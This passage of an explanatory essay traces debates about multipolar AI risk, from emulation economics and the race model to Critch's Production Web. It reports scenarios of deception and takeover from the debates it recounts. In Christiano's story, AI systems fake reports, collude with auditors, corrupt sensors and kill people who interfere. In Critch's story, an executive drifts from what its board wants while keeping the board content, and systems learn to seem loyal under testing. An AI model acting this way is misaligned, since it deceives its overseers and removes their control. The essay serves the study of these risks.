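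Critch also distinguished AI researchers connected with effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good) from those who think about existential risk and those who think about alignment. The three groups overlap heavily, but a statement about what "the field" neglects may not be true of all of them. He thought a lot of research labelled AI ethics was necessary to stop many AI systems from collectively destroying humanity or its environment. An alignment researcher who didn't count ethics as safety work would have seen a larger gap in safety research than Critch did.

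Who counted as part of the community also changed over time. Another reader of Adamczewski's post observed that some people in 2010 must already have thought the main danger was bad people using AI. Perhaps their views hadn't changed, and the community had come to include them. If so, early advocates and newcomers could give conflicting accounts of the field's opinions and both be right about the people they knew.

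### What they had to gain

Clifton's agenda was partly meant to recruit researchers. The Effective Altruism Foundation announced it as its own research agenda and asked for people to work on its questions. Dafoe and his co-authors wanted to establish a new branch of AI research, and Critch and Krueger were promoting research directions. All of them had to decide which earlier work was close enough to count, and a strict standard would have helped their case by making the topic look more neglected.

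The incentive to call a topic neglected lasts as the topic becomes established, and organisations devoted to it seldom say that it now gets enough attention. In 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* still said that most research and policy discussion focused on single agents and less advanced AI.

Ngo and Adamczewski had less to gain, since neither was asking for money or staff for research on multipolar risk. Ngo was criticising the quality of his own community's reasoning, and Adamczewski, according to readers of his post, had moved to a new job and had no time to continue the project. They also made more modest claims than the people who were asking for resources, since both said that others were already making arguments about competition.

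Drexler was promoting his own way of thinking about AI, which he said supported shifting research towards automating AI development. But it led him to play down one of the main dangers in this dispute, so he had no obvious motive to exaggerate how neglected that danger was.

The early advocate had the opposite incentive, because he was defending himself and his colleagues against a suggestion that they had reasoned badly. His claim that they had always worried about multipolar outcomes needs support from texts written at the time. His admission that they may not have written up the arguments clearly is more persuasive, because it weakened his own case. The same is true of the alignment researcher's admission to working on none of the other risks.

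### Shared employers and shared sources

At the end of their Lawfare article, Zwetsloot and Dafoe thanked OpenAI, the Future of Humanity Institute, with which both were connected, and colleagues including Garfinkel, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Jade Leung. The institute also published Drexler's report, and Adamczewski did his analysis there. Zwetsloot, Dafoe, Garfinkel, Drexler and Adamczewski therefore amount to far fewer than five independent witnesses.

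Their connection matters most when they describe what colleagues believed. It matters less when Drexler and Adamczewski describe the argument of *Superintelligence*, because anyone can check their descriptions against the book. They were also questioning Bostrom's argument at the institute he directed, so simple deference is unlikely to explain their agreement. Their criticism also shows that by 2018 people at the centre of the field were disputing the picture of one self-improving machine, which counts against any claim that everyone there took it for granted.

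Ngo worked elsewhere but had contact with this group. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he wrote that he had talked with Drexler several times, read most of his report, and revised a summary of it in response to Drexler's comments. He remained sceptical of many of Drexler's conclusions, so he wasn't just repeating them. He also appears to have reposted Adamczewski's essay for a wider audience.

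Some of the apparent agreement comes from Christiano. Ngo credited him with the argument that people could gradually lose control through economic competition, and Adamczewski credited a similar argument to him and another researcher, Katja Grace. Their accounts confirm that Christiano's view had become well known, but neither writer identified the danger independently.

The history of "value erosion" is harder to trace. Adamczewski used the idea in May 2019, and the EA Forum's *Value erosion* lists a document of that title that Dafoe wrote for the institute in July. It also lists a 2004 paper by Bostrom on the future of human evolution. Dafoe may have given Adamczewski the idea before writing it down, or both may have taken it from conversations around them. Drexler described the general problem when explaining why he had made little effort to credit ideas. He thought that concepts which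 seemed obvious or familiar were best treated as "latent community knowledge" and very likely had earlier sources that he hadn't cited.

Clifton is a more independent witness. He worked for a different organisation, worried mainly about suffering, and published four months before Critch and Krueger. But he cited Drexler and Dafoe, and like Critch and Krueger he drew on Tennenholtz's work on programs that can read each other's code. *CLR's work on multi-agent systems*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, later cited ARCHES and the cooperative AI agenda as examples of related work done for other reasons. It is reasonable to think these researchers had found a real gap, because they wanted research on the same interactions despite having such different aims. But they were all proposing to fill that gap, so their agreement is weaker evidence of how large it was.

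Adamczewski and the early advocate both thought that people had set out the dangers of competition less thoroughly than the danger from a single machine, though they disagreed about how new the arguments were. This is a smaller claim, but it has better support, because neither of them was trying to start such a programme. Adamczewski was questioning the case for AI safety, and the advocate was defending its history.

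## The case that earlier writing had already covered these dangers

The early advocate who corrected Ngo in 2019 said that he and others had worried about competition from the beginning. Texts written before 2017 mostly support him. Bostrom, Shulman and Hanson had all described futures with many machine minds and nobody in overall charge. More than five years before Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article, Bostrom and Shulman had also helped build a mathematical model of laboratories cutting corners to beat one another.

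Many of these texts are about *emulations*, software copies of particular human brains that are detailed enough to do the same work as the original people. An emulated accountant could do a company's books, and anyone with her file and a spare computer could run another copy of her.

### Selecting away what people value

Bostrom made the basic argument in a 2004 paper on the future of human evolution. He thought competition could remove what people care about without ending civilisation, because a trait lasts only if it helps its owner compete or at least puts its owner at very little disadvantage. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, gives happiness, conscious experience and humour as Bostrom's examples of what might largely disappear.

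Suppose two families of emulated accountants start at the same size and reinvest what they earn. One works all the time and grows by 10% a week, while the other spends a little of its time on music and jokes and grows by 9%. After ten years the first family is more than a hundred times as big as the second, even though nobody has attacked the second family and no machine has misunderstood its instructions.

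A rule against overwork would help only if every family obeyed it, and Bostrom thought coordination problems like this might be unsolvable without a singleton.

### An economy that doesn't need workers

Ten years later, Bostrom discussed multipolar outcomes in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*. Notes for an online reading group in January 2015, titled *Superintelligence 17*, summarise the first part of the chapter. Bostrom assumes that cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, in a world with little regulation and strong property rights. Wages then fall to roughly what it costs to run a substitute. If software can do a clerk's job for fifty cents an hour, employers won't pay a human clerk much more than that, which is too little to live on.

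Almost all income then goes to the owners of capital, which includes the machines. Total income is so large that people who own even a modest share of the capital become very rich, while everyone else depends on charity or redistribution. But if new minds cost little to make and each can claim a share of a common fund, the families that copy themselves most often collect the most, and the population grows until nobody has much. Bostrom proposes that parents provide for their offspring from their own money.

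As a contrast, the notes quote the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected that smart machines would always need human partners of some kind. For example, a doctor might become more of a coach and persuader, and the rich would employ many personal servants. According to the notes, this is hard to believe once a machine can do everything a person can do.

*Superintelligence 18*, from the same reading group, covers the bleaker middle of the chapter. Bostrom imagines most humans as "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living on their savings", surrounded by medicines and pleasures they can't afford. Artificial minds might hand over so much of their thinking to outside services that they hardly remain individuals. If consciousness doesn't help them earn a living, they may not be conscious either, and Earth could have an advanced civilisation with nobody there to enjoy it. *Superintelligence 18*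 calls the human poverty unlikely, since people with some investments should do well unless somebody steals their property or tricks them out of it, or their population grows too fast.

### Shulman's superorganisms

The last part of chapter 11 discusses whether a multipolar world might later turn into a singleton. Shulman had given one reason to expect this in 2010. He thought *superorganisms* would win an unregulated competition among emulations. These are groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

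Human workers get tired and bored, but a superorganism can save an emulation at its most alert, start a copy whenever a short job comes up, and delete the copy afterward. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold, but an emulation that cares about its own survival would rather escape than be deleted. When wages barely cover the rent on a computer, even a modest advantage lets superorganisms outbid everyone else for the hardware.

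Government bans on the practice might not last. An economy of emulations might double in size within weeks, so a country that allowed superorganisms could soon have most of the world's economic and military power, and other countries might then abandon their own bans. Competition could also push people to alter emulated minds in risky ways. If an alteration raises output but may cause insanity or a change of values, a group that refuses it may no longer earn enough to survive.

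Shulman also considered a standoff between two armed powers in which a surprise attack would completely destroy the other side, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would regard that loss as a disaster. A superorganism could replace its dead with new copies once it had built more computers, so the threat of retaliation would hardly deter it.

Superorganisms might also be able to stop the competition. Two rival states could form joint teams of inspectors, with copies from each side's ruling family, and send them everywhere in both countries. The states would regularly reset the inspectors to an earlier saved version so they couldn't carry military secrets home. Shulman thought enough arrangements like this would amount to a singleton.

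### Hanson's defence of a world with many minds

Hanson had been writing about wages among copied minds since 1994. In 2008 he debated Yudkowsky on the blog they then shared. Yudkowsky thought one AI might improve itself so quickly that nobody else could keep up. Hanson expected improvements to accumulate across many projects that buy from and copy one another, as in the rest of the economy.

Robin Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* is entirely about a multipolar future. It describes a world where emulations do most of the work, and their owners have modified and selected them to do it well. The book is a counterexample to the claim that nobody had thought seriously about a world with many artificial minds.

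However, Hanson wasn't writing mainly to warn people. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, he compares readers who reject such a future to parents who disown their children, and advises them to look closely at their descendants' lives before deciding. His book covers the scenario in great detail, but it is much weaker evidence that earlier writing had covered the danger.

He also thought Shulman exaggerated the advantages of superorganisms. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he argued that property rights, contracts and trade could easily provide most of the same gains. Teams and companies share values to a fair extent, but nations do so much less, which suggests to him that shared values get harder to maintain as groups grow. A superorganism that keeps replacing its workers with new copies of one saved worker also loses whatever the earlier copies learned in their separate jobs, and it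 may have no easy way to combine a thousand specialists into one mind.

Hanson's reply also contains an early version of the 2019 complaint about AI safety. He described the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, as committed to the idea that "the world will soon be ruled by a single powerful mind", and feared that this had distracted Shulman from thinking about how emulations would really live. The institute had published the paper he was discussing, however, which slightly weakens his complaint.

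### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the most precise of these texts. Armstrong worked at Bostrom's institute, and MIRI noted that Shulman contributed while he was a research fellow there, so both of the field's older organisations were involved.

In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI:

- Each team has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum *µ*, with every value equally likely.
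- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The letter *e* stands for enmity, and when it is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

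A high *µ* means skill matters much more than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues work out the Nash equilibrium, where no team would gain by changing only its own safety level. They do this for three cases: no team knows any team's capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's.

Take two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, and suppose their capabilities turn out to be 1.5 and 1.

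If neither team knows anything about capabilities, each has an even chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety from 100% to 99% raises this chance to about 50.5%, but it also adds a 1% risk of disaster to the half of cases it would have won anyway. It gains nothing overall, so both teams stay completely safe.

If each team knows its own capability, weak teams start taking risks because they would probably lose otherwise. In equilibrium, each team sets its safety level at half its capability, so the stronger team chooses 0.75 and the weaker one 0.5. The stronger team still wins, with a 25% chance of disaster.

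If both capabilities are public, the stronger team knows that it is ahead by exactly 0.5. It can set its safety level at 0.5, because its rival could then draw level only by giving up on safety altogether. If the stronger team were any more cautious, its rival could overtake it. The chance of disaster is now 50%, although neither team has become less skilful or more hostile.

The formulas in the paper give these average risks across all the capabilities the teams might have, with *µ* = 2 throughout:

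| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the safest case is always the one in which no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. They thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to this situation, since people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Either of the other two cases can be the safer one, and public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when skill matters little and enmity is low. Secrecy also makes it harder for teams to trust one another, and Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust and merging teams.

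The model assumes that every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking, which no real developer does. It includes many developers but ends when the first AI succeeds or fails, so it can't describe what happens when several powerful systems interact.

Bostrom discussed a race between AI projects in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* and argued that they should collaborate. He thought this would reduce haste, leave more money for safety, make violent conflict less likely and help people share ideas about controlling AI. He also proposed that people should develop superintelligence only for the good of all humanity.

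### Comparing the claims

In 2019 and 2020, the critics described at least six ways that competition, incentives or numbers could cause harm. Earlier writing states two of them outright and contains weaker or different versions of the other four.

**Races that erode safety.** Armstrong and colleagues describe how races erode safety more precisely than anyone did in 2019. They also mention that their model could apply to other technologies where finishing first brings a large advantage. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mainly add, using the Uber crash as an example, that this can happen even when the prize is less than control of the world.

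**Value loss through competition.** The earlier texts also describe this danger fully, and in more detail than most of the later ones. Bostrom and Shulman both explain how competition could remove happiness or consciousness while the economy keeps growing. Critch and Krueger's human-compatible equilibria are a new idea for addressing the same danger.

Earlier writing made a weaker version of the argument that proxies can displace goals. Critch and Krueger quote a 1960 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who imagined a bottle factory told to produce as much as possible. It makes so many bottles that the owner may go bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped. Bostrom later discussed superintelligent machines that satisfy the wording of a goal but defeat its purpose. Both describe one machine with a bad target, whereas in Christiano's version a whole society gradually loses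 the ability to notice that its targets are bad.

Bostrom had already argued that systems with almost any goal would have reasons to gather resources and to behave well until they were strong. Christiano added an account of how ordinary machine learning could produce such influence-seeking systems.

Shulman also described repeated selection for good performance. He proposed giving thousands or millions of copies of an emulation different kinds of education, testing them and building the next generation from the best. But he was fairly confident that "exhaustive psychological testing" and staged situations would reveal where an emulation's loyalties lay. Christiano feared that tests of this kind would reward systems for seeming loyal. On this point, Shulman's earlier text comes closer to making the mistake Christiano warned about than to anticipating his warning.

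**Strategic instability between states.** Shulman's standoff and Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 submarine example both show deterrence failing, but for different reasons. Shulman's attacker doesn't mind losing most of its population, while the country that escalates in the submarine example acts on ordinary fears. The submarine example is more plausible in the near term because it doesn't depend on copying brains. The idea wasn't original either, but it came from analysts of nuclear strategy, not from writers on superintelligence.

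Earlier writers had proposed partial forms of shared control among several people or groups. Armstrong and colleagues wanted rival teams to merge, and Shulman designed his joint inspections in some detail. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, which is one answer to whose wishes should count. But these proposals don't explain how a group whose members disagree could understand, instruct and stop one AI system from day to day. Critch and Krueger turned that question into a set of research problems.

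### How the later authors used this work

Critch and Krueger cite most of these writers, though often for something other than multipolar danger. In a footnote, they say that Bostrom had "extensively" considered the scenarios on their list of ways people might come to deploy an AI system that humanity couldn't survive. The list includes developers who don't realise what they have built, hackers who steal the code, and terrorists who deploy such a system on purpose. Only one of the five types, uncoordinated development, depends on several groups each contributing a part. The footnote is therefore not an admission that Bostrom had dealt with multipolar scenarios extensively.

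They are clearer about races. They credit both *Superintelligence* and the race model with having argued that competition between developers makes disaster more likely.

They cite Shulman among others for the idea that most large changes to the Earth's air, water or temperature would kill us. They refer to *The Age of Em* when they ask what counts as human survival. They don't say whether humanity would be extinct if all biological humans died and emulations carried on, because they think the answer makes little difference to most current safety research.

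Critch and Krueger might have given earlier writers more credit in one place. They describe companies that run without any people, first in fields such as finance and manufacturing and later in mining or forestry. If these companies could sustain an economy by trading with one another, humans would have nothing left to bargain with. Critch and Krueger cite Alan Turing for the argument that such an economy could become unstoppable, because he wrote in 1951 that we should expect machines eventually to take control. The passage they quote doesn't mention wages, property or trade. Chapter 11 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is a much closer predecessor, but they don't mention it there.

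Zwetsloot and Dafoe name neither Bostrom nor Hanson in the text of their article, which isn't surprising in a short piece for people who work on policy. But Dafoe's centre was part of Bostrom's institute, so he almost certainly knew about this earlier work. Neither he nor Christiano claimed to have discovered the dangers, so the existence of earlier texts doesn't refute their arguments.

### A chapter is not a research programme

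The critics can therefore accept nearly all of this history and still say that very little followed from it. *Superintelligence* has fifteen chapters, and *Superintelligence 17* remarks on how little space multipolar outcomes get. It adds that this probably doesn't reflect a wider consensus that a singleton is more likely or more important. The race model is eight pages long, including references. Shulman's argument is seven pages long, and he ends by calling it a very brief sketch and asking for more rigorous analysis.

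His paper doesn't seem to have had many readers at first, even among the people most likely to care. Someone later posted the abstract on LessWrong, a forum where many people interested in AI risk wrote, under the heading *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, after noticing that nobody had posted or discussed it there. The same person was mystified that Hanson hadn't mentioned it in his recent posts on the economics of emulations.

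The reading group's notes suggest that readers investigate whether one superintelligence is more likely than many, what regulation people would adopt in a multipolar world, and which measures would help such a world turn out well. These basic questions were still suggested projects for volunteers half a year after the book came out.

Another objection, that much of this writing assumed emulated minds while the AI people actually built came from machine learning, is only partly fair. In an Oxford seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman (2010) applied the superorganism argument to any software that could replace human labour and be copied cheaply. Bostrom's argument about wages also applies to any cheap substitute for human workers, emulated or not.

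The parts about values are harder to apply to neural networks. An emulation starts with a human's loyalties, sense of humour and fear of death, so Bostrom and Shulman could ask how competition would erode them. Shulman's practical advice was to choose early emulations carefully and cultivate the benevolent ones. A developer who trains a neural network can't start from a benevolent person. Giving the system acceptable goals is already an unsolved problem, and competition with other systems adds another.

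Bostrom and Shulman also tended to see a multipolar world as something to escape. Shulman hoped that well-chosen emulations would form a singleton before competition changed them too much. Someone with that plan has more reason to study how to reach a good singleton than how thousands of owners and systems could coexist for a century, the problem Critch and Krueger wanted researchers to take up.

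Hanson is the main exception. He expected the world to stay multipolar and wrote more about it than anyone else. But he expected most coordination to happen through property, contracts and trade, so he had little reason to start a research programme on making such a world safe.

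## The case that multipolar failure is mostly an alignment problem

Little research followed the early writing about worlds with many powerful machines. Perhaps nobody got round to it, but if most multipolar failures are really alignment failures, safety researchers were right to give multipolar risk only light attention. Critch's stories of March 2021 are a good test of this defence, and several alignment researchers answered him at length in the comments.

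### The Production Web

The main story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* begins with office software:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language with planning. Competing companies turn it into management software so good that managers let it run their staff.
2. Companies that don't automate fall behind, so nearly all of them do.
3. The most automated companies, in fields such as construction and utilities, trade more and more with one another. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside.
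4. Software and robots replace most of the remaining workers, who get generous retirement packages. Goods become very cheap.
5. The companies stop using human-run banks, which are too slow, and regulators lose the paper trail. Even board members can't tell whether the companies still serve people or only keep them content. The courts find no harm, because consumers are doing so well.
6. People finally realise that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival. By then the factories are well defended and supply everyone's basic needs. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until nobody can live.

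Critch then changes the details, but humanity dies out each time. In a second version, software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate and governments demand detailed reports, but the companies move to countries with looser rules, and stricter countries relax their own rules or decline.

He calls this kind of process a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning one that leads to the same outcome whichever agents carry it out. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it doesn't matter who walks in front. Someone who wants to keep one member of the group away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind.

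In the Production Web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. It corrects for interference, since a company that slows down loses business to one that doesn't. Critch thought it was arguably necessary to intervene in two ways, by making sure that every AI system has a strong preference against human extinction and by reducing the pressure. He credited the idea of an economy that runs without people to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had called it an "ascended economy" in 2016.

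He also describes a war scenario that unfolds faster. Two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each threatens total retaliation. One system malfunctions and falsely reports an attack, and the resulting retaliation kills everyone. The result is the same whether a machine or a human officer acts on the report.

### Why would an aligned company do this?

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, commented that the systems in these stories fail in the ordinary way, because they don't pursue the goals of their own users and owners. Christiano made the same point. Critch had written that each company's objective was roughly to maximise production, and Christiano asked why a company aligned with its shareholders would have that objective. An aligned company would also automate, trade with the others and produce as efficiently as it could. But its shareholders would want something from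 the proceeds, and he couldn't see where it would start spending resources against their interests. If machines could still secure electricity for the factories, aligned machines could put the same effort into securing food and oxygen for their owners.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his example, the automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly, which keeps its decisions close to what the board wants. But the meetings slow the company down, so the board asks for fewer. The chief executive warns that its decisions will drift, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the other boards would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement, perhaps partly because of antitrust law.

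Christiano didn't accept that this executive was nearly aligned, because it keeps the board happy while moving further from what the board really wants, and takes the owners' resources without giving them back. He thought alignment research existed to prevent exactly this behavior.

Christiano seems right about the end of the story. A system that was trying to do what the board wanted would not treat a request for fewer meetings as permission to use up the oxygen. It would stop and warn the board. Critch had also written that the companies' true objectives were opaque products of their training, and he agreed that Christiano could call such companies misaligned.

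The middle of the story is harder to dismiss as an alignment problem, because the boards knowingly accept the drift. One commenter suggested that the answer depends on how much work the meetings take. If a small team can correct the system in a couple of days, it is only slightly misaligned, and the problem is that companies under competition can't spare even those days. If correcting the system takes a large fraction of the effort that went into training it, the system was seriously misaligned from the start.

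### How quickly do careful people lose?

Critch's underlying claim was that entities with no plan for their resources except to acquire more will outcompete those that want something else, such as good relationships with their children. Christiano agreed about the direction but thought the effect was very slow. He estimated that if the average person saves 99% of their income and you save 95%, your share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. On the simplest assumption, that wealth grows at a rate proportional to the saving rate, you would keep about 69% of your original share and be nearly 7,000 times richer, which supports his case better than his own estimate does.

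Critch accepted that keeping humans alive would take few resources in the long run, but he worried about the early years. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A faction that cares only about efficiency emerges in one of them and spreads too gradually for the two cultures' leaders to hold talks about it. The faction makes its own culture more productive, so the other culture tolerates a similar faction to keep up. The machines do what the factions want, and the factions don't mind if humanity disappears.

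Christiano asked why the faction would be more productive, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest. Critch answered that the easiest way for everyone else to gain influence might be to copy the faction's companies or invest in them. Those companies could also work together easily because they would share one simple goal.

Christiano tested this on the widget industries of the United States and China. An American company that gave its know-how to Chinese rivals would do worse than one that sold it, so competition should eliminate the generous company. Critch replied that two monopolies could still agree to charge each other less if both gained. That is true, but companies that served their shareholders would make the same deal, so the deal doesn't explain why the faction wins. They didn't settle the point, and Critch planned another post to clear up the confusion.

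### Two aligned companies

Suppose two mining companies, A and B, each have an AI system that does exactly what its owners want. Each company earns 100 a year. Their waste goes into a river that both groups of owners drink from. A company can treat its own waste for 10. If it doesn't, its waste does 7 worth of damage to each group.

| | B treats its waste | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A treats its waste | A 90, B 90 | A 83, B 93 |
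| A doesn't | A 93, B 83 | A 86, B 86 |

If only A treats its waste, its owners end up with 83 and B's owners with 93. Whatever B does, A's owners gain 3 if A stops, and the same is true for B. Without an enforceable agreement, both companies stop and each group of owners gets 86. If the companies instead sign a contract with a fine of more than 3 for untreated waste, neither can gain by cheating, and each group gets 90. The AI systems are perfectly aligned in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the contract.

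If the damage is 12 instead of 7, a company that spends 10 on treatment saves its own owners 12, so an aligned system would treat the waste without an agreement. With two companies, an agreement is necessary only if the damage is between 5 and 10. Below 5, treatment costs more than it saves everyone combined. Adding companies widens this range, so their owners need an agreement more often. With a hundred such companies on the river, the range is from 0.1 to 10.

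How long A can hold out alone depends on the market. If treatment reduces A's growth from 10% a year to 9%, A will be 74 times its original size after fifty years and will still have 39% of the two companies' combined business. Christiano had this kind of world in mind. But if customers buy only from the cheapest supplier, A may go bankrupt within a year, which is closer to Critch's picture.

So in this example, alignment is enough if each company's waste harms its own owners more than treating it would cost them. Otherwise the owners also need enforceable agreements before the careful companies go under. Even then, a villager downstream who owns no shares is protected only if the owners or the government care about her. Serving shareholders may also mean more than maximising the value of their shares, since, as one commenter pointed out, a company can raise its share price by poisoning its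 shareholders.

Good AI advisers might show both boards this table and draft the contract. Another commenter asked why Critch's automated executives wouldn't do that, since many of them would foresee the same problem. Kosoy thought it plausible that aligning one AI with one person would be enough, because people could then leave the design of cooperative AI to the AI they already had, but she wanted more research on this. Critch replied to Christiano that a highly aligned executive would not automatically be good at bargaining, and Christiano agreed.

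### Governments with honest advisers

Shulman thought governments would step in. In 2021, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan had economies worth more than $40 trillion, and China's was worth more than $14 trillion, out of a world total above $130 trillion. He argued that a handful of governments could therefore force everyone else to slow down, and could sacrifice a lot for safety while staying ahead of smaller rivals. Governments already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers were aligned well enough not to lie about a coming extinction, leaders would hear about it in time, and he expected them to treat it more like nuclear war than like climate change. He thought that aligning each system reasonably well with its operator would remove the large majority of the risk.

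Critch saw at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3% at most. Shulman conceded that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking huge risks, even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. But he found it hard to imagine competition between company boards ending this way without an extreme failure of alignment, in governments as well as companies.

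A commenter then described a war between AI systems that mostly try to serve their leaders. The leaders wrongly assume that a system which beats people at many other things must also be good at military strategy. The system persuades them, in good faith, to make hair-trigger threats. The other side does the same, and the fighting moves too fast for anyone to stop. Shulman doubted that leaders would hand over such decisions completely and irreversibly to systems so bad at forecasting.

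This story is probably a better objection to the alignment reply than the Production Web. An intent-aligned system can make honest mistakes, so the systems in the story can be aligned and still start the war. Shulman's answer works only if the systems are competent or leaders know that they aren't.

Christiano had less faith in the political response. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his reply to Yudkowsky, he wrote that in 2019 he had been "50-50" on whether humanity would rise to the challenge of a new problem with very high stakes, but that the response to COVID had made him less confident. Honest advisers won't help very much if governments ignore clear warnings.

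Shulman's argument also partly supports the people who worried about structure. He called competitive pressure the main reason anyone would give badly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. He thought the most important coordination problems would come early, among the people developing AI, and that aligned systems could do the technical research on multi-agent learning later. His argument counts against Critch's choice of research topics but is consistent with what Zwetsloot and Dafoe said about competition between developers.

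### The step on which Critch and Christiano part

By the end, the two agreed that the world would be better if people could reach more deals that benefit everyone, and that AI might make such deals easier or harder. They also agreed that progress on alignment would help in Critch's scenarios. Critch said that the problem was a failure to cooperate on alignment, and that solving it would take skill at both cooperation and alignment.

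Christiano and Critch disagreed about why companies under strong competition would stop serving their owners. Christiano argued that competition explains why the companies produce and save so much, but that what they do with the proceeds depends on what their AI systems are trying to achieve, so the owners lose out only if those systems are misaligned. Critch argued that competition itself makes the owners lose out, because each board gives up a little more control to keep pace, which it wouldn't do if the boards could bargain with each other. Christiano therefore wanted to make it easier to keep a fast system under control, while Critch wanted to help the boards agree to slow down.

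Christiano also noticed a tension with Critch's earlier argument that industry would solve alignment because customers insist on reliable products. In the Production Web, companies adopt less reliable systems because they are more capable, and the shareholders eventually lose everything. Critch answered that, by default, companies will make their systems only reliable enough to keep each owner competitive, which is not reliable enough to preserve humanity. This answer is consistent, but it implies that industry would leave some of the necessary alignment research undone.

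### Christiano's own story

In April 2021, Christiano posted his own story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. He had written it a few months earlier, and Critch's post reminded him to publish it. *Outer alignment* concerns whether people would really want a system to achieve the objective they train it on.

In the story, AI systems run factories, investment funds and weapons programmes, and the economy changes so quickly that people can judge the systems only by results. Some systems fail early on. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report sales that never happened. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt its communications so that everything appears fine.

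People respond sensibly. They penalise systems for fraud discovered later, and they add cameras, satellites and a second layer of auditors to check the first. When untraceable drones become able to rob and kidnap people, governments pass rules that make somebody answerable for each attack. States sign treaties, which also seem to work. But the systems have learned to make sure nobody ever reports a problem. In the end, machines take over the sensors and data centres, fill the records with reports that everything is perfect, and stop or kill anyone who tries to interfere.

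People still lose everything here, even though governments and regulators coordinate much better than in the Production Web. Christiano told Critch that every machine in the story was misaligned, and that the failure did not come from the way otherwise helpful machines interacted.

Competition still matters in Christiano's story. For a long time people could shut the whole system down, but a country that did this alone would become militarily irrelevant. If the United States and China had agreed to stop together, experts might have had time to find out what the factories were doing. Christiano thought the story would be much less frightening if events moved more slowly, because people would have time to solve the problems.

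He didn't think the story was especially likely. In it, alignment is somewhat harder and society more competent than he expected, and he guessed that each assumption was around the 10th to 20th percentile of what he thought might happen. He also said he hadn't chosen a story in which advance alignment research is particularly valuable, since people would put a huge amount of work into alignment during the crisis itself, with powerful AI to help them. The story shows how alignment could fail in a fairly well-run world, but it is weak evidence about what a researcher in 2021 should have worked on.

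### Where the next researcher does most good

Shah, who wrote a newsletter about alignment research, thought Critch's and Christiano's stories were very similar. Critch's described a failure of coordination and Christiano's a failure of alignment, but Shah thought that removing either failure would make both stories much less plausible. He therefore compared the failures by how much researchers could do about each. He guessed that, other things being equal, one more technical researcher would do more good by working on intent alignment, but he thought the person's interest in each topic mattered more. He later told Critch that he no longer considered the comparison very important.

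Critch agreed enthusiastically that people should follow their interests. But he complained that almost everyone worried about extinction worked on alignment and almost nobody worked on cooperation. If he was right about the numbers, this is the best reply to Shah, because the tenth person to study a problem can usually add more than the thousandth. Cooperation could then be the better choice for a newcomer even if alignment is the bigger problem. Critch was thinking of people who would otherwise work on making AI more capable, and he didn't want Christiano or other alignment researchers to change fields.

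Christiano replied that few people were working on alignment either. He thought the field would be hard to expand quickly if AI progress turned out to be fast, and he doubted that commercial incentives would make the systems safe enough. In 2021, each of them could reasonably say that too few people were working on his subject.

Christiano was sceptical about the technical work that Critch recommended, such as training several AI systems together. He generally saw more value in helping existing people and institutions to coordinate. He also said in his AXRP interview that alignment failure accounted for a minority of the loss he expected from all the ways humanity might fall short of its potential.

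These arguments give technical researchers, but not the wider field, a fairly good excuse for having paid little attention to multipolar risk. Shulman and Christiano both relied on governments and other institutions to do something about competition, and someone had to work out what those institutions should do.

### Several misaligned superintelligences

In a 2022 list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky argued against the hope that several powerful AI systems would keep one another in check. He said superintelligent systems could make reliable deals by reasoning about one another's code. Humans couldn't take part because they can't understand that code, so he expected the machines to cooperate and leave humanity out.

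In Critch's fastest version of the Production Web, for example, three organisations run entirely by software begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. One gets ahead of the other two, and to avoid a conflict they divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors, leaving none for people. Critch explained in the comments that his machines can bargain successfully over simple aims such as production, but not over complicated ones such as protecting human values.

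If Yudkowsky is right, the number of misaligned superintelligences, whether one or twenty, makes little difference to people. People can protect themselves only by building an aligned system, which is another reason to put alignment first.

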